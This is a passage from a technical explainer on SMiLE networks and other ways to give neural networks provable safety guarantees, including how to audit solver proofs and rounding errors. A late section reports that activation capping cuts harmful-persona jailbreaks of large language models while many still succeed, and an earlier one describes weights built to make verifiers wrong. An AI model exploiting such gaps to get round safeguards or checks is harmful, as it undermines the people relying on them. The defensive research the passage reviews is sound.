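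At 11.2 seconds per thousand images, each image takes about 11 milliseconds. Many applications could tolerate that delay in exchange for an extra 8.4 percentage points of verified accuracy. The difference matters more when a system must certify thousands of images per second or runs on weak hardware. An application that needs only the prediction can also skip CROWN-IBP's certification step, whereas a SMiLE network always has to evaluate its auxiliary models.

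### Small networks and single runs

All of these results come from small networks. The layer sizes that Francobaldi lists give the backbone for the digit benchmark roughly 19,000 parameters and the largest forecasting backbone about 21,000. The digit network's two auxiliary models have 12,560 parameters together, about two thirds as many as its backbone. We can't tell from these experiments how accurate a SMiLE network with a much larger backbone would be.

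Francobaldi and colleagues state in their conference paper's reproducibility checklist that they did not use statistical tests to judge differences in performance. With 1,000 test images, a verified accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so the gap of more than eight points to CROWN-IBP is far too large to be due to chance. Chance could explain the differences of up to half a point between the verified accuracies for different ε. The differences of 0.004 to 0.012 in R² between single-input designs have no published error estimate.

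The same research group designed the method, chose most of the benchmarks and ran the comparisons. The group tuned the training settings for SMiLE and the compared methods in pilot experiments, but left the settings specific to CROWN-IBP at their defaults. No independent group appears to have published a replication. Francobaldi and his co-authors have released the code for both conference papers, so others could repeat the digit experiment with ReLU bounds and a robust linear classifier for comparison.

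## Judging whether the guarantee holds in the deployed network

Someone who receives a SMiLE network labeled "proved safe" has to find out what the solver proved, for which inputs, and whether the proof applies to the deployed network, because accuracy figures don't show whether the guarantee is valid.

### The solver's final status

For a two-input property, the search accepts only counterexamples with a positive violation. The solver therefore proves the property only if it returns "infeasible", which means it has ruled out every candidate. Francobaldi's algorithm sets the violation bound to zero only in this case. Some solvers can also return "infeasible or unbounded", which doesn't prove the property unless a further run shows that the problem is infeasible.

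If the check ran out of time, the supplier has only an upper bound on the violation, which Francobaldi and colleagues call "a form of partial certification". The user has to add that bound to the permitted change, so a robustness limit of 1.25 might become 1.28.

For a single-input property, the search has a solution whenever some input satisfies Q, because an input with a harmless embedding counts as a violation of zero. The log then shows both the largest violation found so far and an upper limit on what the solver could still find, which are easy to confuse. After one second, the largest violation found may be zero while the upper limit is 3. The property is proved only when the upper limit reaches zero.

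An "infeasible" status can also be correct only because no input in the domain satisfies Q, in which case any network would pass. Suppose a rule applies above 100 degrees, but the network receives temperatures rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the property file still contains the number 100, no input satisfies Q. To detect this, one can repeat the search without the requirement on the output. This second search should find an input. If it is also infeasible, no input satisfies Q.

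### The inputs the solver searched

The solver searches only inputs between fixed lower and upper limits, and the written property may cover more inputs than that. Francobaldi states the robustness property for every list of real numbers, although his search needs a bounded domain. He also gives each pixel's range as −1 to 1, although he scales the pixels to between 0 and 1. Searching the wider range would still cover all real images, but it would also enforce the property on pixel values below 0, which real images don't have. The limits in the property file show which range the solver used.

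Real inputs can leave the domain when a sensor fails or a data supplier changes its units. With the bounds t − 0.1 and t + 0.1, the small network from the earlier sections provably stays below 2 for t between 0 and 1, but at t = 1.6 it returns 2.1. Clipping doesn't prevent this, because the bounds move with the input.

Constant bounds are safer here because, if the property applies to every input, the proof uses only the box and the head, so the guarantee also holds outside the domain.

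In other cases, an engineer can reject inputs outside the domain or move each one to the nearest permitted value before it enters the network. In the example, 1.6 becomes 1 and the output is 1.5. The prediction may be poor, but it satisfies the property. Moving inputs this way also preserves robustness, fairness and monotonicity guarantees, because it never moves two inputs further apart or reverses their order. It can fail to preserve a guarantee that covers only inputs at least a certain distance apart, because it may bring two inputs closer than that.

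### What the written property means

A valid proof can still concern the wrong requirement. In the forecasting benchmark, Francobaldi describes a limit on the difference between neighbouring predictions as a form of stability, but the network predicts step-to-step changes, not the values themselves. If it predicts four changes of 10, the differences between them are all zero and the property holds, even though the original quantity rises by 40. To prevent large jumps in the forecast itself, an operator would have to limit the size of each predicted change.

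The fairness property also guarantees less than its name suggests. Even a small permitted change in the score can reverse a decision. At the loosest limit for reoffending, 1.0, changing the race feature could move the score from −0.5 to 0.5, which would raise the predicted probability of reoffending from 38% to 62%. The property compares only people who are identical in every other feature, so it doesn't restrict the influence of features correlated with race.

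How the data represents a feature also matters. Francobaldi uses a single yes-or-no feature for race. Many datasets instead have one column for each group, so moving a person from one group to another changes two columns. A property file that let only one column change would compare real people with people who belong to two groups or to none. The solver might then prove the property without comparing any two possible applicants.

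For monotonicity, the property file should give the size of any permitted fall in the output.

### Rounding errors

The proof is about real numbers, but the deployed network calculates with floating-point numbers, which store only a limited number of digits. The common 32-bit format has 24 binary digits, so it can't distinguish 16,777,217 from 16,777,216. Suppose a head has three weights, −16,777,216, −1 and 16,777,216, and the box fixes all three components at 1:

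```
exact result:     −16,777,216 − 1 + 16,777,216 = −1

32-bit result:    −16,777,216 − 1   rounds to −16,777,216
                  −16,777,216 + 16,777,216 = 0
```

If the property requires an output of at most −0.5, the proof is correct and the deployed network still breaks the property.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such weights, but rounding errors have made verifiers wrong in practice. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents an efficient search for inputs that refute a complete verifier's claims about the robustness of a pretrained network. Jia and Rinard also constructed networks whose architecture and weights cause an incomplete verifier to give wrong results. The second attack should concern anyone who buys a verified network, because the supplier chooses the weights. They conclude that a verifier must model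 floating-point calculations accurately or conservatively, both in the network and in the verifier.

SMiLE doesn't yet meet this standard. Francobaldi and Lombardi acknowledge that a formally correct version must account for solver tolerances and floating-point errors. They provide formulations for the tolerances but leave robust handling of floating-point errors to future work.

A solver tolerance is the small amount by which the solver lets a solution violate a limit. In the search for counterexamples, this mostly errs on the safe side because it admits extra candidates, but during a repair it can leave the head slightly outside the limit. The effect is largest for mutually exclusive labels, where the solver multiplies a 0-or-1 variable by a large number M. If it accepts 0.00001 as zero and M is 1,000, it can treat a score of 0.01 as negative. Francobaldi and Lombardi had to correct for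 this to get consistent results with exclusive labels, but not with linear inequalities.

Even with tolerances that admit extra candidates, the solver could wrongly discard a real counterexample because it rounds while ruling candidates out.

### Where rounding matters in a SMiLE network

A rounding error in any layer of an ordinary verified network can affect the guarantee, but in a SMiLE network only the auxiliary models and the head need an error analysis. Errors in the backbone cannot affect the guarantee, because clipping forces any backbone output into the box. Clipping adds no rounding error, since it only compares numbers and selects one.

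An engineer can compress the backbone, run it on a different chip or even retrain it without repeating the proof, as long as the auxiliary models and the head stay the same. The guarantee still holds, although accuracy may change. For two-input properties, it holds even if two machines compute slightly different embeddings for the same input, because the relaxed check already allows for this.

Clipping may not remove the special value "not a number", which a computer returns for undefined operations such as infinity minus infinity, because many numerical libraries pass this value through a minimum or maximum. The system should check for it and return no prediction if it appears.

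A margin on the requirement covers the remaining errors. If the output must not exceed 2, the supplier can enforce y ≤ 1.999. The deployed network's output then stays within the original limit as long as the errors total less than 0.001.

One can estimate the necessary margin for the digit network. Adding n terms in 32-bit arithmetic causes an error of at most about n · 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. Each linear bound adds 784 products and a constant. Suppose the absolute values of these terms add up to at most 10, and those of the head's weights to at most 2:

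```
error in each bound:             785 · 2⁻²⁴ · 10  ≈ 0.0005
error in the score:              2 · 0.0005       ≈ 0.001
error in a difference of scores: 2 · 0.001        ≈ 0.002
```

The head's own rounding error is much smaller. If the supplier limited the change in the score to 1.24, the margin of 0.01 would be about five times as large as these errors, so the guarantee of 1.25 would still hold. With 16-bit numbers, the estimated error would be about 8,000 times larger and would exceed the limit. The auxiliary models and the head should therefore keep 32-bit precision even if the backbone doesn't.

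### Repeating the proof without trusting the solver

A claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check than a single violation, but for a linear program the solver can supply a short certificate. This is a list of multipliers that combine the constraints into the desired limit. For the small network with the bounds t − 0.1 and t + 0.1, the certificate is:

```
2 times   z₁ ≤ t + 0.1      gives   2z₁ ≤ 2t + 0.2
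1 times   z₂ ≥ t − 0.1      gives   −z₂ ≤ −t + 0.1
1 times   t ≤ 1             gives     t ≤ 1

sum:      2z₁ − z₂ ≤ 1.3,   so   y = 2z₁ − z₂ + 0.5 ≤ 1.8
```

A reader can check the solver's list of multipliers by hand or with a short program that uses exact fractions. The check doesn't depend on how the solver found the multipliers or rounded along the way. A mixed-integer search needs such a list for every branch the solver ruled out, so its certificate can be very long.

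The digit networks don't need a solver for this re-check if their bounds never flip. The corner rule gives the largest possible score for one image and the smallest possible score for the other. Both are linear in the pixels, so their difference has the form

constant + the sum over all pixels j of (αⱼx′ⱼ − βⱼx″ⱼ).

The two values of each pixel must lie in the domain and differ by at most δ, but they don't depend on the other pixels, so one can maximise each term separately. The permitted pairs of values form a hexagon, so the maximum is at one of six corners. With 784 pixels, the re-check takes 4,704 small calculations, plus a corner-rule check for each of the eight components to show that its bounds can't flip. Every floating-point weight is an exact fraction, so a program can do all of this without rounding.

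Networks are harder to check when their auxiliary models contain ReLUs. In the fairness benchmarks, the four auxiliary models for a pair of inputs contain 16 ReLUs in total, which gives at most 65,536 on/off patterns. A checker could examine each pattern separately, though yes-or-no features and flipped bounds would add cases.

### Using the guarantee on a single image

In the digit benchmark, the robustness guarantee lets the running system certify every score outside the interval from −ε to ε and warn about the rest. Suppose δ = 0.1 and ε = 1.25. An image with a score of 1.9 passes, because any permitted change leaves a score of at least 0.65. This certificate means that if someone altered the image within the limit, the network would have given the original the same answer, though that answer, "zero", may be wrong. An image with a score of −0.8 gets a warning, because the guarantee doesn't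 rule out a rise to 0.45, which would change the answer. The image may still be unaltered, and there may be no harmful change within the limit.

An attacker can still cause warnings. A permitted change to an image with a score of 1.9 might lower the score to 0.65, which the system would flag. Only a score above 2.5 or below −2.5 rules this out. Such a score also certifies the prediction against changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, because a change of that size is equivalent to two steps of at most 0.1 per pixel, each moving the score by at most 1.25.

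CROWN-IBP's local certificates can cover the image with a score of −0.8 if the network is stable around it. For example, the computed bounds might show that permitted changes can't raise its score above −0.1. The global rule can't take this local stability into account because ε has to cover the least stable part of the whole domain.

Each local certificate depends on its own calculation, which must handle rounding correctly, whereas the global certificates all depend on one earlier proof. If that proof used the wrong domain or the wrong weights, every global certificate may be invalid.

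### What to ask for

A buyer or regulator should request four things:

- The weights in the file that runs in production, including the auxiliary models, the clipping step and the head. A checksum should show that the last two-part check, of the auxiliary models and the head, used these weights and not an earlier version from before the final repair.
- The property file, with the limits of the input domain, the formulas for Q and R, any permitted tolerance, and the scaling that turns raw data into network inputs.
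- The complete solver log of the final search, with its status, the upper limit on the violation, the solver's tolerances and the value of M.
- An independent re-check by someone other than the supplier, preferably in exact arithmetic or at least with a different solver.

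## Choosing between learned boxes and other ways to a guarantee

An engineer can guarantee many single-input properties by correcting the network's output, which is simpler than using a learned box and usually loses less accuracy. Boxes are more useful for two-input properties, where correction often fails, but a network designed around the particular property is another option.

### Correcting the output

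The small network from the earlier sections, with the head y = 2z₁ − z₂ + 0.5, had to keep its output at or below 2. SMiLE's repair lowered outputs that were already within this limit, because the box contained false counterexamples. Replacing y with min(y, 2) guarantees the same limit without a solver, a box or any retraining. The network's real outputs never exceed 1.5, so this change doesn't affect them.

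This is the simplest case of a projection, which moves a forbidden output to the nearest permitted one and leaves permitted outputs alone. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, handle several linear limits at once and make the correction the last layer of the network, so that training takes it into account. If the limits are b_low ≤ Ay ≤ b_high, the layer returns

y + A⁺ · [max(0, b_low − Ay) − max(0, Ay − b_high)].

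The matrix A⁺, the pseudoinverse of A, converts a required change in Ay into a change in y. For example, if two forecasts of 1.0 and 0.7 must differ by at most 0.1, their difference is 0.2 too large, so the layer returns 0.9 and 0.8. Both A and the limits may depend on the input.

The formula requires that no row of A be a combination of the others, so A can have at most as many rows as there are outputs. SMiLE's forecasting property meets this condition because it limits three differences between four forecasts. A triangular safe region does not, because it needs three limits on two outputs. For such cases, Min and Azizan propose using a solver to find the nearest permitted point for each prediction. This is a tiny problem with two outputs, and the solver lets the network reach the whole triangle, whereas a constant box covers at most two thirds of it.

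Min and Azizan also prove that a network with their layer can still approximate any continuous function that obeys the limits. The layer leaves permitted outputs unchanged and moves forbidden ones only in proportion to how far they violate the limits, so a network that is close to a permitted target before correction stays close to it afterward. This theorem does not hold for learned boxes in general, because a constant or linear box can exclude permitted functions however large the backbone is.

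Physical laws often lead to nonlinear equations, for which there is usually no closed formula. Lastruccio and Schweidtmann (2025), in *ENFORCE*, replace the equation with its tangent at the current prediction, project onto the tangent, and repeat until the violation falls below a tolerance. Suppose two outputs must satisfy y₁² + y₂² = 1 and the network predicts (1.2, 0):

```
prediction          (1.2, 0)        violation 0.44
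after one step      (1.0167, 0)     violation 0.0336
after two steps     (1.0001, 0)     violation 0.0003
```

From (0, 0) the procedure would not move, because the tangent gives no direction there. The guarantee is conditional because Lastruccio and Schweidtmann prove convergence only for predictions that start close enough to a permitted point, and their algorithm stops after a maximum number of steps even if a violation remains. But the algorithm calculates the violation, so the system can withhold any output whose violation still exceeds the tolerance.

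### Where correction fails

Output correction can enforce exclusive labels without a slow search, because the guarantee requires only a permitted answer, not the nearest one. The system can go through the labels from the highest score to the lowest and keep each one that does not conflict with a label it has already kept. Output correction was very slow in the labelling benchmark because a solver searched for the nearest permitted answer, which is NP-hard when there are many overlapping exclusions.

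This shortcut can reduce accuracy. Suppose label A scores 1.0, labels B and C score 0.9 each, and A excludes both B and C. The shortcut returns A alone, although B and C together score 1.8. For some rules, finding any permitted answer is as hard as 3-SAT. If such a rule is the same for every input, the engineer can find one permitted answer in advance and return it whenever the network's answer is forbidden. Correction becomes impractical only when a hard rule also changes with the input.

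Two-input properties are a more serious obstacle, because the running system receives only one input and would need the network's outputs for every input it could be paired with. This is possible if there are only a few such inputs. When race is a yes-or-no feature, the system can run the network once with each value and return the average. Two applicants who differ only in race then get the same output, which satisfies the fairness property with ε = 0. This doubles the running time but needs no proof about the backbone.

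For robustness, every input has infinitely many partners. For monotonicity, the system could return the network's largest output over all smaller inputs. The result would never fall as the input rises, but finding that maximum means searching through the whole backbone, the NP-hard problem that SMiLE avoids.

### Changing the weights with a solver

*DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) uses a solver during training instead of at run time. Gradient descent trains every layer except the last. Interval arithmetic then computes a box for the last layer's inputs, and the algorithm looks for last-layer weights that satisfy the property throughout this box. It first tries a few sets of weights along the gradient. If none satisfies the property, a solver searches for weights that do and that fit as many training examples as possible.

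The method resembles SMiLE with a constant box, except that the box is computed and there is no clipping. Any change to an earlier layer moves the box and invalidates the proof, so the algorithm keeps a version of the network from just before such a change. If the property depends on certain input features, extra connections copy them directly to the last layer, where the solver can use them.

The guarantee covers every input within the chosen limits, which Goyal and colleagues set to the smallest and largest values in the data. They compared their method with penalising violations during training, which gives no guarantee. On a task that predicts household expenses, a network trained with penalties satisfied the rules for 93.5% of examples. But for 97% of examples, a verifier found a violation by changing each feature by at most a tenth of its range.

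Goyal and colleagues left output correction out of their comparison because they consider it suitable only for simple constraints. It would nevertheless work on all five of their tasks:

- The expenses must satisfy two linear limits on five outputs, which fit Min and Azizan's formula.
- A rule that denies certain loans can overwrite the network's answer.
- A rule that Beatles songs must be rock or pop can restrict the choice to those two.
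- Four digits whose sum must exceed 10 have only 10,000 combinations to check.
- Four kinds of sushi can be put in only 24 orders of preference.

The published results show how the costs differ. The times below are multiples of those for a network without a guarantee:

| Method and task | Training time | Prediction time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardNet, curve that must avoid certain regions | 2.5 | 6 | Mean squared error 0.16 instead of 1.85 |
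| HardNet, optimisation with 100 variables | 17 | 21 | Within 1.3% of a numerical solver |
| ENFORCE, simulated distillation | 3.7 | 60 | Mean squared error 1.2 · 10⁻⁷ instead of 0.76 · 10⁻⁷ |
| ENFORCE, optimisation with 150 nonlinear equations | 6.6 | 70 | Within 6% of a numerical solver |
| DeepSaDe, household expenses | 450 | No added step | Mean squared error 38.4 instead of 30.5 |
| DeepSaDe, four digits | 71 | No added step | All four correct in 6.6% of cases instead of 23.9% |

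HardNet's large gain on the curve comes from a test in which the limits supplied information missing from the training data. The networks learned from 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2, and the test extended from −2 to 2. For the distillation task, Lastruccio and Schweidtmann write that ENFORCE had the lowest prediction error, but their table lists a lower error for the unconstrained network.

The multiples for prediction time are misleadingly high because the plain networks are tiny. In one of ENFORCE's tests, the correction added 6 milliseconds per thousand predictions. Lastruccio and Schweidtmann point out that this time does not depend on the backbone, so it could become negligible for a large network.

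### Certified training and later verification

Certified training makes a network easier to prove robust without adding anything to it. During training, the algorithm sends a small range around each example through the network and penalises the worst output that the computed bounds allow. If the small network's input may vary by 0.1, interval arithmetic gives each component of its embedding the range t ± 0.1 and its output the range t + 0.5 ± 0.3, although the output actually varies by only 0.1. The head y = z₁ + 0.5 returns the same outputs and would make the computed range exact, so penalising the worst case pushes the weights towards such a head.

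Francobaldi and colleagues describe the loss of CROWN-IBP, the competing method in the digit benchmark, as a weighted mix of ordinary error and worst-case error, with weights that change on a schedule. The trained network has no global guarantee, so the system must certify each image separately. These certificates use the full network, which is probably a major reason CROWN-IBP verified more digits than SMiLE.

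An engineer can also train an ordinary network and check it with a verifier afterwards. A successful proof doesn't reduce accuracy or slow prediction. If the verifier finds a real violation, the engineer has to retrain without knowing whether the next network will pass. For a small network with few inputs, this approach is worth trying before any special architecture, since dedicated verifiers are much faster than the general solver in Francobaldi's comparison.

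### Networks that satisfy one property by design

Some properties follow from the network's architecture. If every weight is zero or positive and every activation function is increasing, raising an input never lowers any layer's output, so it never lowers the network's output either. The network is then exactly monotone, with no tolerance for violations and no need for a solver. Under SMiLE's relaxed check, requiring exact monotonicity means the backbone can have no influence on the output.

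A network with weights restricted in this way can compute only convex functions if all its units are ReLUs, so its output cannot rise and then level off. Adding units that compute min(0, x), which do level off, removes this limitation. If monotonicity should apply only to income, the designer has to restrict only the weights through which income affects the output.

Another approach limits how fast the output can change. A network is Lipschitz-bounded with constant K if changing the input by δ never changes the output by more than K·δ, which is a global robustness guarantee. In the earlier example, a robustness property with δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.271 forced a SMiLE network with linear auxiliary models to miss x³ by at least about 0.15 somewhere between −1 and 1. A Lipschitz constant of 2.71 guarantees the same property. A function within this limit can follow x³ until the slope reaches 2.71,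 at x = ±0.95, and then continue in a straight line, which misses x³ by at most 0.007 on the same interval.

It is hard to build the limit into the layers without making it too strict. The usual bound multiplies together the most that each layer can amplify a change. For |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), the first layer doesn't amplify a change and the last adds two terms, so the bound is 2, although the true constant is 1. A designer who caps the product at 1 would have to scale this network down to |x|/2.

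Francobaldi and colleagues cite several monotone designs that constrain weights or activations, but do not compare SMiLE's monotone curves with any of them. They criticise such methods for their narrow scope. That criticism is fair for properties with no known design, but monotonicity, robustness and fairness towards a single feature all have one.

### Recording a range instead of learning one

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) started a proof at a late layer before SMiLE did. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, they applied this idea to an Audi network that takes camera images and returns the next waypoint for a car. They ran the training images through the network and recorded the smallest and largest value of each unit in a late layer. A solver then checked only the layers after that one, assuming that values would stay within the recorded ranges. While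 the car drives, a monitor warns if any value leaves its range.

Nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a formula over pixels, so Cheng and colleagues defined Q by training a small additional network to recognise the condition from the same late layer. The proof does not cover images that meet the condition but that this network misses. If such images make up a share γ of all inputs, Cheng and colleagues claim only a statistical guarantee of 1 − γ. For some conditions, such as traffic in adjacent lanes, the additional network did little better than chance.

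With these assumptions, they could prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right, but not that it never suggests driving straight ahead there. Recording a range for each unit separately was often too coarse, so they sometimes also recorded the differences between neighbouring units. In the small network, where the two components are always equal, the difference would be zero, which leaves only the diagonal of the box and proves y ≤ 1.5.

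A monitor can use such shapes more easily than a clipping step can, because it only has to test whether a point lies inside.

The two methods also behave differently when a value leaves its range. Suppose the small network has the recorded box [0, 1] × [0, 1] and receives t = 1.6. With a monitor, it returns 2.1 and a warning, and the proof no longer applies. The system then needs a safe alternative, such as handing control to the driver. With clipping, the embedding becomes (1, 1) and the output 1.5, so the guarantee holds, but there is no warning that the input was unusual. An engineer could get both the guarantee and the warning by clipping the embedding and raising a warning whenever clipping changes it.

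Warnings can be rare. If N recorded images and a new one come from the same source, the chance that the new image's value for a given unit falls outside the recorded range is at most 2/(N + 1). With eight units and 10,000 recorded images, a new image falls outside the box at most 0.16% of the time. This assumes that road conditions do not change and that the recorded images were not used for training. Cheng and colleagues did use theirs for training.

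### Large models

Francobaldi and colleagues leave transformers to future work because SMiLE's auxiliary models need an input of fixed size, and text varies in length. Constant bounds don't depend on the input, so a designer could already use them in a transformer that forecasts a single number. But capping the output y with min(y, 2) would enforce the same limit. Output correction is therefore the most practical option for a large model with simple numerical outputs.

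For a model that writes text, researchers have limited internal activations without proving anything about the output. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) introduces activation capping, which resembles clipping in one direction. The direction v separates a model's activations when it answers as its usual assistant from those when it plays another role. At selected layers, the method changes the activation h to

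h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h extends along v. If v has length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ = 3 and the threshold τ is 5, the method adds 2v and raises the value to exactly 5. Activations already above the threshold stay the same.

The experiments capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. On 1,100 prompts that tell the model to adopt a harmful persona, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%. It did not lower performance on four benchmarks of general ability. Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so about a quarter to a third would still succeed with it.

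This measured effect is useful, but it doesn't guarantee any limit on what the model can write. The cap guarantees only that ⟨h, v⟩ is at least τ, and h can still take any value in every other direction. In each model, roughly ten more layers of attention and nonlinear functions then process h. Even if the cap came just before an affine head, a word's score would have a limit only if its weights pointed exactly along v or exactly against it. Caps in many directions could enclose the activation completely, but a proof would still have to cover all the later layers and would need a formula for "harmful".

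The thresholds also depend on the data used to set them. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured Qwen3-32B's usual activations in 31 languages. Only the English average was above the English threshold, so the cap would change the model's usual activations in the other 30. The change would be largest in languages with little text on the web. Yoo et al. did not test how capped models answer in those languages.

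### Which route to take

Where the table names two routes, the first is usually simpler.

| What must hold | Size of model | Time available per prediction | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few linear limits on the outputs | Any | Very little | Correct the output with a formula |
| Many linear limits, or a curved convex region | Any | Enough for a small solver | Project the output with a solver |
| Many linear limits | Small or medium | Very little | SMiLE, if its boxes can cover the useful part of the safe region |
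| Nonlinear equations | Any | Enough for several steps | Repeated projection, withholding outputs that still violate the equations |
| Labels that exclude each other | Any | Very little | Keep labels in order of score, or use SMiLE if this costs too much accuracy |
| No effect of a feature with few values | Any | Very little | Leave the feature out, or average over its values if there is time for several runs |
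| Monotonicity | Any that the designer can restrict | Very little | A monotone design |
| Robustness around each input | Small or medium | About 10 milliseconds | Certified training and a check of each input |
| Robustness over the whole domain | Any that the designer can restrict | Very little | A Lipschitz-bounded design |
| Another two-input rule with a generous tolerance | Small or medium, with few inputs | Very little | SMiLE, after trying a dedicated verifier on an ordinary network |
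| A condition on images that has no formula | Large, with a few simple final layers | Enough for a monitor | Recorded ranges, with a safe alternative when the monitor warns |
| No harmful text | Large language model | Any | No proof available; activation capping can lower the measured rate |
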